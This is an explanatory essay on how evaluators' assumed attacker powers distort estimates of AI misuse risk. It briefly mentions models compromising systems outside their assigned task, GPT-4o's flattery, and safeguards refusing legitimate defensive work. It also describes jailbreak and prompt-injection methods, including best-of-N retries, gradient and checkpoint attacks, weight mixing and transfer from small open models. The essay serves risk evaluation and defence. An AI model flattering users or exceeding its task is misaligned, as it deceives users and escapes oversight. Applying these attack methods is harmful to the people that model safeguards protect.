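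*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested people on laboratory work, which they could not complete just by copying an AI's answer. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without AI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants used harmless substitutes to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but their only other instructions were the goal of each task. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

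Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.62 times that rate. At the upper end, about 17 percent of novices would succeed with AI.

Experts and professional forecasters had expected 27 percent of participants to succeed with AI and 12 percent without it. The tasks were harder than expected, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

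Other results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without AI, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. After the trial, the team pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

| | Fine-tuned gpt-oss (biology) | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
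|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the tasks | The model alone | Novices | Novices |
| Safeguards | Trained away | Left in place | Safety filters off |
| Extra training for the model | Yes | No | No |
| Physical work | No | No | Yes |
| Obtaining materials in practice | No | No | No, the organisers supplied them |
| Avoiding detection in practice | No | No | No |
| Main result | Mostly below o3 on OpenAI's tests | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |

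At the time of the trial, o3 already outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the discrepancy comes from how people write benchmarks. An expert has phrased each question in technical terms and included the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter or notice that a reply is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

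A later analysis of the trial casts doubt on the idea, which the gap between benchmark and laboratory might suggest, that hands-on skill will keep novices from succeeding however good the models become. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) looked at a step that required no hands-on skill, choosing which pieces of DNA to join. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to produce the right DNA, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

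But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and four of those joined them by the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 / 29 = 41 percent. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might also have been worse at the bench. If so, 41 percent is too high for the group as a whole.

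The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. This fits the original results, in which joining DNA was the only task that fewer people finished with AI than without it. The analysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger benefit. Nobody appears to have published one yet, although developers have begun to test related skills in simulation. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out by itself.

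Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. Their trial put people in a real laboratory, but elicitation was weak. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. An organiser of the trial writes in a post for METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill at using it. Participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well, and outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. But the trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to find equipment, buy materials or combine the tasks into one project. Its result could therefore be above or below what real attackers would achieve.

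Neither kind of study measures the harm that society cares about, so someone has to judge what a result implies about it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. This is a rare attempt to convert a laboratory result into a change in risk, but most of the people surveyed had expected AI to help far more in the original trial than it did.

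## How much do unlimited attempts, compute and inside knowledge exaggerate the danger?

A model that gives harmful help once in every thousand tries is a small risk if attackers get 20 tries and a large one if they get 1,000. When the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2 percent after 20 tries,

1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 63 percent after 1,000 tries.

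Test attackers' advantages over real ones exaggerate the danger by very different amounts. If evaluators allow 1,000 tries and real attackers get only 20, the extra tries add 61 percentage points of slack, which is the part of the worst-case harm that comes from advantages real attackers lack. Test attackers may also have more computing power than real ones, or know things about the model's training that outsiders don't.

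### Some requests never succeed

The 63 percent figure is correct if every request has the same chance of success on every try. Suppose instead that one request in ten has a 1 percent chance per try and the other nine never work. The average chance per try is still 0.1 percent, and 20 tries still break about 2 percent of the requests, but 1,000 tries break only 10 percent. An evaluator who runs 20 tries can't tell these two models apart.

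As a baseline for comparing attacks, Luo and Han (2026) sent 100 undisguised harmful requests to six models in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They counted a request as broken if at least one reply was harmful, and repeated the test with different limits on the number of tries. The last column of the table is an extrapolation from their result at 5 tries, not a result from their paper, and it assumes that all requests are equally hard.

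| Model | 5 tries (%) | 15 tries (%) | 36 tries (%) | 80 tries (%) | Expected at 80 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58 | 83 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 56 | 63 | 67 | 100 |
| Llama 3 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 56 |
| Llama 2 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 48 |

The assumption fails badly for every model except Vicuna. Most requests that fail in 5 tries evidently still fail in 80. Going from 5 tries to 80 raises the attack success rate by 40 points for Vicuna but only 4 for GPT-4o, so evaluators can't apply a standard discount for a generous limit on tries. Some of these added successes may be false alarms by the judging model.

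Success can also grow faster than the formula predicts, because an attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next prompt may have better odds on each new attempt.

Other researchers have looked for a formula that fits repeated attempts better, mostly by studying best-of-N attacks, which try many random variations of a request. Several studies described the results with a power law, in which every tenfold increase in tries divides the share of unbroken requests by the same factor. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that the factor grew with the number of tries. The exponent, which determines the factor, rose from 0.1 after two tries to more than 2 after somewhere between 100 and 1,000. Ten times as many tries would leave 79 percent of the surviving requests unbroken at an exponent of 0.1, but only 1 percent at an exponent of 2.

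Biroli's explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. If p<sub>b</sub> is the chance that one try breaks request b, then

share broken after N tries = 1 − average over all requests of (1 − p<sub>b</sub>)<sup>N</sup>.

This also explains reports that the share of unbroken requests starts to fall exponentially after many tries. Once only the hardest request in the test set is left, the curve describes one request with the same chance of success on every try, so it falls exponentially. A larger test set delays this change, so the change reflects the test set more than the model.

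Biroli fitted a five-parameter version of this formula to results from at most 100 tries and used it to predict the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000. Across three ways of judging the replies, the predictions were off by a factor of at most about 1.2, compared with 1.4 to 20 for a fixed power law. But Biroli tested these predictions on only two small models, and most of the experiments varied the requests by adding noise to their embeddings, which customers of a closed service can't do. When people checked replies from one of the models that the judges had called harmful, they agreed with only 14 percent of one judge's verdicts and 79 percent of the other's. These limits make the results better evidence about the shape of the curve than about its height.

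### Bans, rate limits and crowds

A service that bans suspicious users changes the sum. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, gets the account banned with probability b, and otherwise leaves the attacker free to try again. However patient the attacker is, the chance of succeeding before a ban is

p / (p + b).

With p at 0.1 percent and an invented b of 1 percent, this is 9 percent. With b at 5 percent it is 2 percent, the same as for an attacker who gets exactly 20 tries. But when b is 1 percent, an attacker who can open ten accounts gets back to 61 percent (1 − 0.909<sup>10</sup>), so bans help only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get.

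Rate limits mostly delay an attacker. At 50 tries a day, 1,000 tries take 20 days. The attacker's eventual chance of success stays the same unless the operator notices the attempts or changes the model in the meantime.

Limiting each user's attempts and banning suspicious accounts don't help much against a crowd. A thousand people can make one attempt each without any of them looking suspicious. If one of them finds a prompt that works for everyone and posts it online, the others need only one attempt. Evaluators worried about reusable prompts should therefore count all attackers' attempts together, and a limit that looks absurdly high for one person may be realistic for the public. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model, where nobody can ban them.

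### Comparing success rates at different budgets

In tests by Luo and Han, an attack in which one language model refines prompts for another broke 75 percent of the requests on Vicuna in 80 tries. Plain requests did better, achieving 98 percent in the same number of tries. The attack would look like an improvement if its result were compared with the 58 percent that plain requests achieved in 5 tries.

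Changing the budget can also change which of two attacks does better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that rewrites the request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 replies per request and the story attack could collect only one. When both could collect five, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

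Even with equal budgets, success rates aren't comparable if the judges differ. The same researchers sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no attack. One judge counted 50 percent of the requests as broken, while a check for refusal phrases counted 100 percent. Luo and Han's figure for Llama 2 after 80 tries was 9 percent, but they used different requests and a third judge.

### Risk as a function of compute

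Even tries are a poor unit of effort, because one step of a gradient attack takes far more computation than sending a ready-made prompt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore replace the single success rate with a curve that shows how the risk rises with the number of arithmetic operations. For an attack that may take up to λ steps on each request,

R(λ) = requests broken within λ steps / all requests,

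C(λ) = operations spent on all requests within λ steps / all requests.

The attack spends no more steps on a request once it has succeeded. Suppose each step costs 10 units and the attack is run on four requests. It succeeds on one at step 1, another at step 2 and a third at step 4, but never on the last. After two steps, the risk is 50 percent and the average cost is (10 + 20 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 17.5 units. After four steps, the risk is 75 percent and the average cost is 27.5 units. Plotting the risk R against the average cost C for each λ gives the risk-compute curve. An evaluator can read off the risk at a realistic attacker's budget and at the budget used in the test. The difference is the slack due to compute, at least for that attack.

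Running a model with N weights on L tokens takes about 2NL operations. One step of the gradient attack runs the target on 128 candidate prompts and computes a gradient, which the team counts as three more runs. For a model with 7 billion weights and a prompt of 100 tokens, that comes to

131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 ≈ 183 trillion operations.

The same model needs only about 3.5 trillion operations to write a 250-token reply. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needed to succeed on half of 200 harmful requests, for three sizes of Qwen2.5.

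| Attack | 0.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion | Broken after ten steps, 7 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 73 |
| Rewriting by a second model | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 97 |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 94 |

The gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the template attack needed less than three times as much. Most of the twentyfold increase comes from running a bigger model. The largest has about 15 times as many weights, so the number of steps can't have grown by much more than a third. An evaluator who measured only the gradient attack would overestimate the compute needed to break the largest model by a factor of about 18, since the template attack needs only 22.8 trillion operations.

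Later training can reduce the compute an attack needs. Tulu 3, an open model whose developers published it at several stages of training, was hardest to break after it had learned from example answers. At that stage, template attacks needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half the requests, but after two further stages they needed only 25.7 trillion. In another model, the compute needed varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with cybercrime requiring far less than harassment.

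The published totals may leave out the compute used by the judge. By the paper's own formula and figures, a single reading by the judge takes about 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 = 32 trillion operations, more than the published total for some of the attacks. If the totals do leave out the judge, they may describe a human attacker better, since a person can read the replies without a model. The paper's other summary measure, average efficiency, divides the area under the curve by the largest compute budget. The result is the curve's average height, a share of requests, but the paper reports it as risk per trillion operations.

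The provider of a closed service runs the target model and charges customers by the amount of text, not the number of operations. The dollar estimates by Timm and colleagues are for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Their toolkit contains 67 techniques that combine into more than 100 million variants, and they tried 1,000 randomly chosen variants on each model.

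About one in 16 variants was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5. At an average of $58 per universal jailbreak, each variant therefore cost a little under $4, ignoring the team's correction for near-duplicates. Of the experts' combinations, 77 percent were universal for Grok, so at the same price per variant, finding one would cost about $5 plus the expert's time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only 18 universal jailbreaks among the 1,000 variants.

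The team found no universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could give only a minimum cost for each model. Finding none in 1,000 random tries is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3 percent, which could mean as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a space of 100 million variants. The minimums apply only to this search method, because the team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

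### What a developer knows

An attacker may also learn things that only the developer knows. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, attacked models fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. Early checkpoints are easy to attack, and each checkpoint differs only slightly from the next. The team therefore attacked the early checkpoints first and used each successful attack as the starting point for the next checkpoint, until it reached the finished model.

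Access to checkpoints greatly increased the attack's success. Against the stronger of two defences, a standard gradient attack on the finished version of Llama 3 8B succeeded on 6 percent of 50 test prompts. With checkpoints, the highest success rate among the three models tested was 96 percent against that defence and 100 percent against the weaker one. The standard attack improved only slightly when given as many steps as the checkpoint attack, so nearly all of the gain came from the extra information rather than extra computation. Success meant only that the model printed a word the attacker had chosen, so these rates don't measure how often attacks such as stealing someone's emails would succeed.

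Outsiders don't have the checkpoints, but they could use the same attack, because it is a piece of text that anyone could put in a document. The worst attack open to an outsider is therefore as harmful as the worst one open to the developer. Using the checkpoints narrowed the search gap, and the resulting increase exaggerates the danger only if outsiders would never find such texts on their own.

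Outsiders who lack the checkpoints would probably still succeed. When the developer has published both the original model and the defended one, an attacker can mix their weights in different proportions to make substitutes for the missing checkpoints. Yang and colleagues did this and succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. They also optimised a single attack text on a defended Llama 3 model, and it worked 64 percent of the time on a defended Llama 3.1 model that Meta had released, whose checkpoints they didn't have. Texts optimised on models from other families never worked on Meta's model. Since then, two other teams have broken the same defences with attacks that need no checkpoints.

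### Measuring powers against a proven limit

In privacy research, a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn makes it easier to measure the value of each power. Suppose two sets of training data are identical except for one record, and an attacker who sees the result of training tries to guess which set the developer used. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

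Pr(result in S with one data set) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr(result in S with the other) + δ.

The number ε limits the leakage, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 4, a particular result can be up to e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55 times as likely with one data set as with the other. If ε is 0.3, that maximum falls to about 1.35.

In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) trained models with a proven limit on leakage and tested them against six attackers of increasing power. The weakest could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. With the limit set at 4, it demonstrated leakage of 0.31. The strongest could watch every intermediate version of the model, insert gradients of its own choosing and design the whole data set. It demonstrated leakage of 3.6, close to the maximum possible.

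Part of the gap between 0.31 and 3.6 comes from statistical caution. The weakest attacker recognised the record in 1.7 percent of the trials that included it, and wrongly claimed to see it in 0.2 percent of the others. The ratio of these rates is 8.5, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.1. The team reported 0.31 because so few successes leave a lot of uncertainty, and it wanted a figure that was unlikely to be too high.

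Some powers helped the attacker more than others. Seeing the intermediate models barely helped an attacker who had planted one malicious record. It helped more when the attacker could also change that record during training. On a set of shopping data with a limit of 2, the demonstrated leakage rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Control over the gradients helped much more. A power can therefore look worthless until the attacker gains another one, so evaluators who test each power separately and add up the effects may get the total wrong.

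Nasr and colleagues wrote that a low audit result could mean either that the proven limit is too pessimistic for that attacker (slack) or that the attack is weak (a search gap). *Beyond Membership* (2025) traces the question back to 2019, when the first such audit of this training method also found leakage far below the limit. It describes the audits since then as closing much of that distance.

Later results suggest that a good part of the gap seen in 2021 came from weak attacks rather than slack in the limit. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that audits have since come within about 30 percent of the limit under several threat models, including some in which the attacker sees only the finished model. But not all of these audits resemble real attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*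 (2025) warns that auditors sometimes train on artificial data sets that can ruin a model's usefulness.

Modi and colleagues also added a filter that removes unusual records during training. The filter did not change the proven limit, but existing audits then found almost no leakage. It is again unclear whether the filtered method leaks less or nobody has yet built the right attack for it.

### Would anyone bother?

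An attack can be possible and still be a poor choice for a criminal. Apruzzese and colleagues express this view in the title of their 2022 paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that most companies should not pay for models that resist adversarial examples, because attacks are unlikely or other measures stop them more cheaply. It classifies attacks as realistic, unrealistic, impractical or manageable without a robust model.

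Their argument rests on a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a company loses by choosing the robust model. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models are equally good when

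z = A × p.

If the standard model is 95 percent accurate and attacks make up 1 percent of inputs, the break-even drop in accuracy, z, is 0.95 points. A robust model that scores below 94.05 percent therefore costs the company more than it saves, even before counting the extra training.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does the same harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much harm, the same reasoning justifies giving up 8.7 points of accuracy, and if it does a hundred times as much, 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. Their advice suits a shop's recommendation system better than a model that could help someone make a weapon.

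The share of attacks isn't fixed either, because attackers shift to whatever is easiest. Someone who can break Grok 4.5 for $58 has little reason to spend more on another model. If Grok's developer blocks that attack, more expensive ones become worthwhile.

### Powers that became real

Chosen-ciphertext attacks turned out to be possible in practice, although they once seemed to be only a theoretical concern because nobody would knowingly decrypt messages for an enemy. In such an attack, the attacker can have messages of their own choosing decrypted and uses the results to read a different message. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some secure web servers allowed something close to this, because their error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format. Each reply revealed very little, so the attacker needed around a million of them to recover the key to a recorded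 session.

Open releases can similarly give attackers powers over AI models. In 2026, Ehghaghi and colleagues used gradients from a small open model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, to write attack strings for the much larger Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed service. The attack succeeded on 15 percent of requests and didn't need the larger model's gradients. The success rate soon stopped rising with more computation, and the team did not report the rate without the strings. This laboratory demonstration showed a modest effect, but repeating it takes very little equipment.

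Cheaper AI labour could also remove an attacker's need for expertise. If an AI agent could combine known tricks as well as the experts who attacked Grok, a test that assumed an expert attacker would no longer exaggerate the danger.

Modi and colleagues point out that a developer can limit attackers to a weaker threat model by computing all the gradients and not publishing checkpoints. But the mixing experiment by Yang and colleagues showed that withholding checkpoints protects much less once the original and defended weights are both public.

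## What should be decided when the strong attack succeeds, and when it fails?

A successful attack with full access to a model counts directly against publishing the weights, but much less against offering the model through a text box. Before they start, evaluators should therefore write down which powers real attackers will have and how much harm would change the decision. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang compares this to the plans medical researchers file before a trial, which stop them from choosing a method of analysis after seeing the results.

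The test can then proceed in stages:

1. Run the strong attack and every available text attack, and count a request as broken if any of them succeeds.
2. If the harm is below the limit, check the search, for instance with planted weaknesses.
3. If the harm is above the limit, check whether the attack supplied the harmful content itself.
4. Remove one power that real attackers lack and search again. Repeat until the harm falls below the limit or only real powers are left.
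5. If the harm has fallen below the limit, check the search used at that stage too.

Evaluators need to search for a new attack each time they remove one of the attacker's powers. An attack designed around embeddings will fail when the attacker can only enter text, but some text might still work. The last check matters for the same reason. Searching over text is harder than searching over vectors, so the harm may seem to vanish only because the search got worse. If the harm rises after evaluators remove a power, the earlier search missed a more harmful attack.

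*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares attackers who can and cannot see a Qwen model's replies. On a sample of 100 harmful behaviours, an attacker who adapted to the replies succeeded on 72 without a defence and 48 with a layered one. An attacker who never saw the replies succeeded on 70 without the defence and 41 with it. Fixed attack prompts succeeded on 33 and 11 percent. With the defence in place, testing with the adaptive attacker therefore overstated the danger from an attacker who can't see replies by 7 points, while testing with fixed prompts would have understated it by 30.

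### Releasing weights

Once a model's weights are public, attackers can use gradients, control embeddings, fine-tune the model and make unlimited attempts, but how much skill, money and data they have remains uncertain. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. They point out that a professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Evaluators therefore shouldn't discount a fine-tuning attack that few people could carry out, since any one of them could share the result.

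A failed attack supports release if the search for attacks was good and the attacker had the tools that downloaders will have, including web search. The publisher learns little from a successful attack on the model's refusals, since Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. They estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The publisher still has to find out how capable the model is once it complies, how much that adds to what attackers already have, and whether attackers could use its answers to cause real harm.

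Developers can release a model in stages. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing dual-use risks. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework by Tse and colleagues gives this as an example of good practice, but Z.AI helped write the framework, so the example isn't independent evidence that the approach worked. Each group of testers can also find only the weaknesses that its access allows. For example, testers who can only send the model text can't discover how it responds to fine-tuning.

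### Running a closed service

Customers of a closed service can send text, usually a limited number of times, and some can fine-tune the model through the provider. If a strong attack fails after a good search, that is reassuring about all these customers, provided the test covered everything the product can do, such as searching the web.

When the strong attack succeeds, the operator has to test the complete service against an attacker with realistic powers. Xin, Chen and colleagues criticise earlier jailbreak studies in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* for testing only the model and leaving out the filters that services usually add. The surrounding software can make a large difference. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites preliminary OpenAI experiments on a model's tendency to compromise computer systems outside its assigned task. This tendency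 could be more than 100 times lower with the production software and instructions than in the research set-up. The experiments concern the model's own behaviour, so they don't show that hostile users would succeed 100 times less often.

Some harm may remain even after the attacker loses every unrealistic power. Suppose a toxicologist and a poisoner send a chatbot the same question with the same explanation. If the chatbot has no other information, it can't help one more often than the other. An operator who wants it to answer 80 percent of such questions from toxicologists must accept that it will also answer 80 percent of the same questions from poisoners.

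*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* generalises this into a trilemma: a service can't combine useful capability, reliable safety and open access if attackers can copy all the evidence it uses to judge a request. A better score against known jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that the deployed service is safer against someone who copies a legitimate request. The paper proposes a trusted credential, such as proof of employment at a laboratory. This reduces harm only if the credential is hard to copy and predicts what people will do with the answers, and it shuts out legitimate users who can't get one.

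### Choosing between defences

A developer comparing defences doesn't need a bound on the harm, but the test has to rank the defences in the same order as real attacks would. The ranking of unlearned models under tampering attacks did not reliably predict their ranking under prompt attacks. The safest comparison therefore gives the test attacker the same capabilities that real attackers will have, and adapts the search for attacks to each defence.

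A failed attack is evidence for a defence only if the attack works against other targets. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures models with and without an attack and reports the difference as a "resilience gap". For some models the gap was near zero or negative. A negative gap means the attack did worse than asking directly, so it can't have been close to the worst case for that model. When a strong attack breaks every defence, the developer has to weaken it until the defences' results differ, then confirm that the weaker attacker resembles a real one.

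Small differences between defences may also be due to the scoring. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts. Models in the middle of the rankings often changed places.

Defences also differ in how many harmless requests they block. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* reports that, on Qwen, a reminder to behave responsibly lowered attack success by 11.7 points for each added point of false refusals. The layered defence gave more protection overall, but lowered attack success by only 2.9 points for each added point of false refusals.

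The best choice can be a defence with a lower ratio of attack reduction to added false refusals. Suppose a reminder lowers attack success by 12 points and adds 1 point of false refusals, while a layered defence lowers it by 29 and adds 10. Moving from the reminder to the layered defence lowers attack success by another 17 points and adds 9 points of false refusals. This is worthwhile for an operator who considers a point of attack success at least 0.53 times (9 / 17) as bad as a point of false refusals.

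Developers combining defences need to know whether those defences fail on the same requests, since a second filter that misses the same attacks as the first adds no protection. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) comes with a published record of which harmful behaviours got past the safeguards, so others can check whether the failures overlap.

### What a false alarm and a missed danger cost

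The figures in this example are invented. A company plans to launch a chatbot and will accept harmful help on at most 5 of 100 test requests. Its evaluators begin with an embedding attack, rule out injection, and remove the attacker's powers one at a time.

| Attacker's powers | Requests broken (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Sets embeddings, 1,000 tries, filters off | 60 |
| Types text and uses gradients, 1,000 tries, filters off | 30 |
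| Types text without gradients, 1,000 tries, filters off | 28 |
| Types text without gradients, 1,000 tries, filters on | 6 |
| Types text without gradients, 20 tries, filters on | 2 |

Gradients made almost no difference, and most of the harm depended on embedding control or on turning the filters off. But the result meets the limit only in the last row, so the company needs good reason to believe it can hold attackers to 20 tries.

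The evaluators then check their last search. They plant 20 serious weaknesses, meaning ones that would let a customer exceed the limit within 20 tries, and a second team finds 12 of them (60 percent). If they had thought there was a 40 percent chance of a real weakness like this, the failed search lowers it to

(0.4 × 0.4) / (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 21 percent.

The company can launch now, add a stricter filter, or delay the launch and fix any weakness first. The filter would prevent 80 percent of the loss from a weakness but cost $2 million in refused legitimate requests. The delay would cost $10 million. The table gives the expected cost of each option in millions of dollars.

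| Loss if a serious weakness exists | Launch now | Add the filter | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **1.1** | 2.2 | 10 |
| 50 | 10.5 | **4.1** | 10 |
| 500 | 105 | 23 | **10** |

The company should launch if the possible loss is below about $12 million, add the filter if it is between that and about $190 million, and delay if it is higher. If the possible loss were $5 million and the company delayed because of the 60 in the first row, the false alarm would cost it $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $1.1 million. If the possible loss were $500 million and the company launched because of the 2 in the last row, it would accept an expected loss of $105 million.

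A better search may be worth paying for. Suppose launching with a weakness would lose the company $50 million, and more work could raise the share of weaknesses found from 60 to 95 percent. The extra work has an 18 percent chance of finding a weakness, in which case the company delays at a cost of $10 million. If it finds none, the chance of a weakness falls to 3 percent, and the company can launch at an expected cost of $1.6 million. Before counting the price of the extra work, the expected cost is about $3.2 million, compared with $4.1 million for adding the filter now, so the company should pay up to about $0.9 million for the work.

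The decision changes if the company plans to publish the weights. Anyone who downloads them can use the embedding attack and turn off the filter, so the weakness is certain and the company can't rely on the filter. If holding the weights back also costs $10 million, publishing is better only if the loss would be smaller.

The decision also depends on whose losses count. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* observes that when an unready system passes a test, the people harmed usually had no part in the measurement. If the weakness would cost the public $495 million and the company $5 million, a company that counts only its own losses will launch, even though delaying would cost far less overall. A product team can run a pilot before committing, but a regulator often has to rely on pre-launch evidence or require that the launch be reversible.

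### What current documents require

Tse and colleagues write that developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Their strongest attacker has money and computing power "comparable to a developer team". They also want the tests to cover many other kinds of tampering, including pruning, merging models and editing activations. They want developers to repeat affected tests after any material change to the model or its tools.

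They also write that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, while tampering tests give tighter upper bounds. This is too optimistic for open weights, where real attackers have the same powers as the testers. The testers have almost no advantage to compensate for attacks they fail to find, so the result is usually another lower bound, though a higher one.

The framework sorts models into a green zone (full release), a yellow zone (restricted or staged release) and a red zone (no release), but sets no numerical limits for open-weight models. Developers are expected to judge the model's capability together with who could use it and where, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues recommend a lower capability limit for open models than for closed ones. A lower limit makes sense for scores measured before tampering. If the score comes from a maliciously fine-tuned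 version, lowering the limit because attackers can fine-tune the model would count the same danger twice. The lack of monitoring would still justify some reduction.

The framework is voluntary. According to the framework, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk to carry out model evaluations and adversarial testing. Someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

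Zhang describes the leading developers' safety policies as if-then commitments, under which a company adds specified safeguards or restricts access if a model's capabilities cross a threshold. Nearly all of these policies have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how strong the attacker is assumed to be. Anthropic, for example, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. For safeguards against misuse, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that uses test results to support a safety claim.

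Developers have fallen well short of these recommendations. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is true of tests that use attacks real people could carry out. When the attacker has unrealistic powers, a failed attack is more informative than a successful one, but only if the search for attacks was good.

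### How cautious should developers be?

The argument for caution is strongest for open weights, because nobody can recall them. When GPT-4o proved too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to an earlier version, which it could not have done with an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. A published model also has to withstand attacks that nobody has invented yet, while the operator of a closed service can respond to each new attack as it appears. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that someone finds a serious new attack, the chance of at least one in five years is 41 percent (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). But a five-year-old model may add little to what attackers can do with newer ones.

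Withholding a model also has drawbacks. Tse and colleagues list uses that depend on open weights, such as processing sensitive data locally, adapting models to neglected languages, and letting security teams look for flaws without relying on a few companies. They cite the second *International AI Safety Report* for the view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. Safeguards on closed services can also block useful work. Scale Labs, part of the AI company Scale, criticizes most safety benchmarks for counting every refusal as a success, even when the model has refused to help someone defend a computer system.

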